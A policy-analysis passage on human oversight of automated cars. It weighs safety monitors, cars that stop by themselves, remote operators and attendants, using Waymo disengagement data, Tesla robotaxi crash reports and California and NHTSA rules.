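Counting each of those 29,000 disengagements as an avoided crash would overstate the operators' value about a thousandfold. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to maintain speed. This adds one to the count, although nobody was in danger.

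Disengagement counts from private owners are misleading for similar reasons. Hetzner describes a project in which volunteers using Tesla's driver assistance logged a "critical" disengagement about every 340 miles in mid-2025. By Tesla's figures, the average American driver goes about 700,000 miles between crashes. If each critical disengagement had prevented a crash, the system alone would have crashed about 2,000 times as often as a human driver, which is hard to believe. A driver who fears a crash has good reason to intervene before finding out whether the car would have avoided it.

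A low disengagement count can be just as misleading. A company can report fewer disengagements by telling its operators to wait longer before taking over, but this makes the testing more dangerous. The count also leaves out failures that the operator never noticed.

In early 2025 Tesla claimed 7.44 million miles between crashes for cars using its driver assistance. Hetzner points out that this figure depends on supervising drivers who intervened before a collision, so it measures the driver and the software together.

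Data on needless interventions that cause crashes are much harder to find. Even counting every Waymo disengagement as needless, operators prevented more contacts than they caused if fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements caused a contact. Operators also prevented 29 contacts, more than the 17 that occurred with an operator aboard. Condition 4, that the person does not cause new crashes by intervening needlessly, therefore probably held well enough for these operators. However, the count of contacts may not include crashes that happened some time after an operator took the wheel.

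### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla's robotaxis are a harder test of whether a person on board makes the vehicle safer, because many of the monitors had few controls. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, the monitors sat in the front passenger seat. The touchscreen had buttons to make the car pull over or stop in its lane, according to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. Within days, a car turned towards a space that a delivery truck was reversing into. Futurism reports that the monitor pressed "Stop In Lane" just in time.

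A stop button is enough when the car is moving slowly and stopping solves the problem. A monitor who has only that button cannot steer the car round a cyclist or accelerate it off a railway line. If the monitor at the crossing had reacted a few seconds later, pressing the button might have stopped the car on the tracks.

Electrek (2025), a news site on electric cars, argued that putting Tesla's monitor in the passenger seat was "purely for optics" and made the cars less safe, because someone in the driver's seat has more ways to correct an error. The point about controls is sound, but the claim about Tesla's motive is a guess. Electrek later reported that Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat when the service expanded to highways on 1 September 2025. Colorado's vetoed truck bill would have allowed a monitor in the passenger seat at highway speed without even a stop button.

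Monitors also have to decide when to use the controls. Dnistran's *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (2025) describes a monitor who let the car circle a busy car park while it searched for the exit. Perhaps he saw no danger, but a monitor who waits for the software to correct itself may also wait when there is danger.

Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes for nearly a year before releasing them in 2026. They cover 17 crashes and minor contacts from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor on board. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributes eight to other road users and two to a remote driver. In the remaining seven, the automated car made the contact. In one of these, a dog ran into the road, and in another the car hit a kerb after a puncture. In the other five, the car drove into a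 chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck at 1 to 18 mph, injuring no one.

A monitor who saw those objects in time could have stopped the car. The descriptions mention no attempt to stop it and do not record where the monitor sat. Some of the objects, such as the pole behind a reversing car, may have been hard to see. But the five cases show that having an employee in the car did not reliably prevent even slow collisions with stationary objects.

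The crash reports do not show how useful Tesla's monitors were overall, because a crash that a monitor prevents is not reported. Given five reported crashes, the monitors caught half of the failures if they prevented five similar crashes, but 95% if they prevented 95. People outside the company could tell only if Tesla published the monitors' interventions, with simulations like Waymo's.

The crash rate does not show whether a person on board makes the vehicle safer either. Fortune (2026) reported about one robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles by mid-January, while Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxi figure uses estimated mileage. It also includes incidents that an ordinary driver might never report, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary car, so the comparison makes the robotaxis look worse than they were.

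### What happened when the monitors left

Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in "a few" Austin cars in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). By 18 October, its cars had driven 3.1 million miles (5 million km) with no safety employee aboard. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports the company's claim that no robotaxi injured anyone over that distance and its estimate that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions.

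Tesla chose that measure, which counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It also decided which cars could run without a monitor, and on which streets. Even so, the figures limit how much the last monitors can have been helping. If they had still been preventing three injury crashes per million km, removing them should have led to about 15 more such crashes over that distance. They may have been preventing scrapes, or been useful mainly in the first months, when the software was worse.

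Some automated cars still have a human monitor on board. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* records a monitor aboard a car that drove into a flooded pothole in August 2026. The law still requires a safety driver at the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, began carrying passengers in Austin in early September, and the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) is evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). The production car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person inside cannot take over the driving. A law requiring a licensed person on board would not make such a car safer unless it also required controls for that person to use.

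### A car that stops by itself

A vehicle that can reach a safe stop unaided does not need anyone to take over when it detects a fault. In one of the 17 Tesla reports, uneven pavement punctured a rear tyre, the car slowed to pull over, and the damaged tyre touched a kerb at about 17 mph. The minimal risk manoeuvre was untidy, but nobody was hurt, and the car did not wait ten seconds for a distracted person to respond.

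The manoeuvre does not remedy silent failures, though a passenger who notices one can help a little. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes an emergency button that asks the car to pull over immediately and connects the rider to support. The button is sensible, but pulling over takes longer than braking, and a passenger has no duty to watch.

A stopped car may protect its passengers but still endanger people outside it, for example by stopping in front of a fire station. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers described driverless vehicles that had blocked ambulances, driven into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Mondaq (2026) reports that the agency treated this as a "functional insufficiency" in the vehicles rather than a collection of rare events. The letter set no performance standard, so developers still have to work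 out what counts as good enough.

### Help from a remote operator

Remote assistance can mean advising the software or driving the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff do not drive and only give advice, which the software can accept or reject. The company allows one exception, in which a trained employee moves a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but said it had used this only in training. Tesla's remote operators can drive the car. By September 2026 Tesla had reported five collisions under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

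These five crashes are the clearest public examples of human intervention leading to a collision. In July 2025 a car would not move, and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. Remotely driven cars later hit a construction barricade, a tree stump, a parked SUV and a rubbish container. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so these crashes could be one intervention in ten or one in 10,000. The operators usually had a reason to act because the car was stuck, but staying put might have been safer than driving over the kerb.

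The July crash also shows a drawback of seating the monitor on the passenger side. A monitor at the wheel could probably have driven the car away without a remote operator, who had to judge the kerb through a camera. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places this monitor behind the wheel, but other accounts put Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat that month. If Engadget is right, it is odd that the monitor asked a remote operator to drive.

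Advising a car remotely seems safer than driving it remotely when the car can still detect obstacles. A delayed video image matters less if the software can reject a suggestion that would take the car into a fence. Neither is suited to avoiding a pedestrian two seconds ahead, because the remote operator would first have to notice the problem and understand the scene.

Remote help can also fail for many vehicles at once. If a power cut stops 200 cars and the company has 20 operators on duty, most of the cars must wait. California's SB 1246 requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but the company also needs enough operators to handle them.

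### Attendants and local technicians

An attendant can be useful without reacting quickly. She could see which way a police officer is pointing, or move a stranded car if it had controls for driving at walking pace. She would need a licence to move it, but she would need much less vigilance than a monitor does, because the car would already be stationary.

An attendant could prevent some needless emergency callouts by waking sleeping passengers, who can look unconscious from outside or through a cabin camera. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes a man riding home in Los Angeles from a birthday party who woke to find firefighters opening the door of his robotaxi and asking whether he was all right. An attendant could have woken him in a few seconds. The case also gives legislators a reason not to make a paying passenger the responsible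 person, since many people take taxis at night because they are tired or have been drinking.

However, keeping an attendant in every car is expensive. If each car in a fleet of 100 needed hands-on help once a month, the fleet would need help about three times a day. The company would need 100 attendants on duty whenever the whole fleet was running, and most would finish their shift without having to help. A few technicians stationed around the city could handle the same problems, although each might take 15 minutes to arrive.

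Once SB 1246 takes effect, companies must send a technician immediately after learning that a car is stuck or obstructing traffic, or when emergency officials ask. The technician must be able to drive the car away manually or tow it. Legal 500 reports that since July 2026 California has also required companies to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and to fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link. A firefighter can therefore talk to someone at once, even if nobody can reach the car for a while.

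The penalties are less demanding, since cities can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle only if it blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes. That is far too long for someone in a burning building. The reporting rules may put more pressure on companies, because they must record how quickly their technicians respond, and the state will publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer. If technicians regularly arrive too late, legislators will have evidence for requiring attendants, for example in dense city centres or during large public events.

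The table gives a judgement of what each arrangement could do in five situations.

| Situation | Monitor at the wheel | Car that stops unaided | Remote assistance | Attendant or technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fails to detect a pedestrian | May brake in time | No help | Usually too slow | No help until afterwards |
| Car detects a failed sensor | Can take over | Stops without help | Can advise after the stop | Can help stranded passengers |
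| Car is stuck behind a parked lorry | Can drive round it | Stays put and may block the lane | Often enough | Can move the car if it has controls |
| Car blocks a fire engine | Can move it quickly | May be the cause of the problem | Helps if the connection works and staff are free | Attendant can act at once; technician must travel |
| Passenger does not wake up | Can check after stopping | No help | Can speak through the car and call for help | Attendant can check at once; technician must travel |

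Only the monitor has any chance of preventing the first crash. A company could cover the other four with remote staff, a car that stops safely, and local technicians who arrive quickly enough.

### Which duty suits which stage

Requiring someone to monitor the vehicle makes sense during early testing, because failures are frequent, nobody knows their true rate, and Waymo's figures suggest that trained operators prevent many more contacts than they cause. The operator should sit where she can steer and brake, and should be selected, trained and supervised to the standard that professional test driving requires. A stop button in the passenger seat is a poor substitute for a steering wheel and brake except at low speed.

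A duty to take over on request suits a later stage, when the system drives safely in limited conditions and can stop by itself if nobody responds. Safety should not depend on the person catching failures that come without warning, so the government has to be satisfied that these are rare enough before it lets her look away from the road.

The case for giving someone on board a driving duty is weak once a vehicle can complete whole journeys and stop safely without help. Fortune (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent human-driven one. If Waymo is roughly right, a mandatory monitor would have few serious crashes left to prevent, and the requirement could lead to more deaths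 if the expense kept such cars off the road. Requiring an attendant on board may still be worthwhile for frail passengers, school transport or places where technicians cannot arrive quickly.

Condition 4 is therefore easiest to meet when the system is poor and the person is well trained. For a private owner watching a highly reliable car, nobody has published the figures needed to check whether it is met. Legislators could ask for these figures before deciding when a monitor may leave: the number of interventions, how many of them prevented a crash, according to simulations, and every collision within, say, 30 seconds of a human taking control. A fixed expiry date could remove the monitor while she is still needed, or keep her there for years after she has begun to cause more crashes than she prevents.
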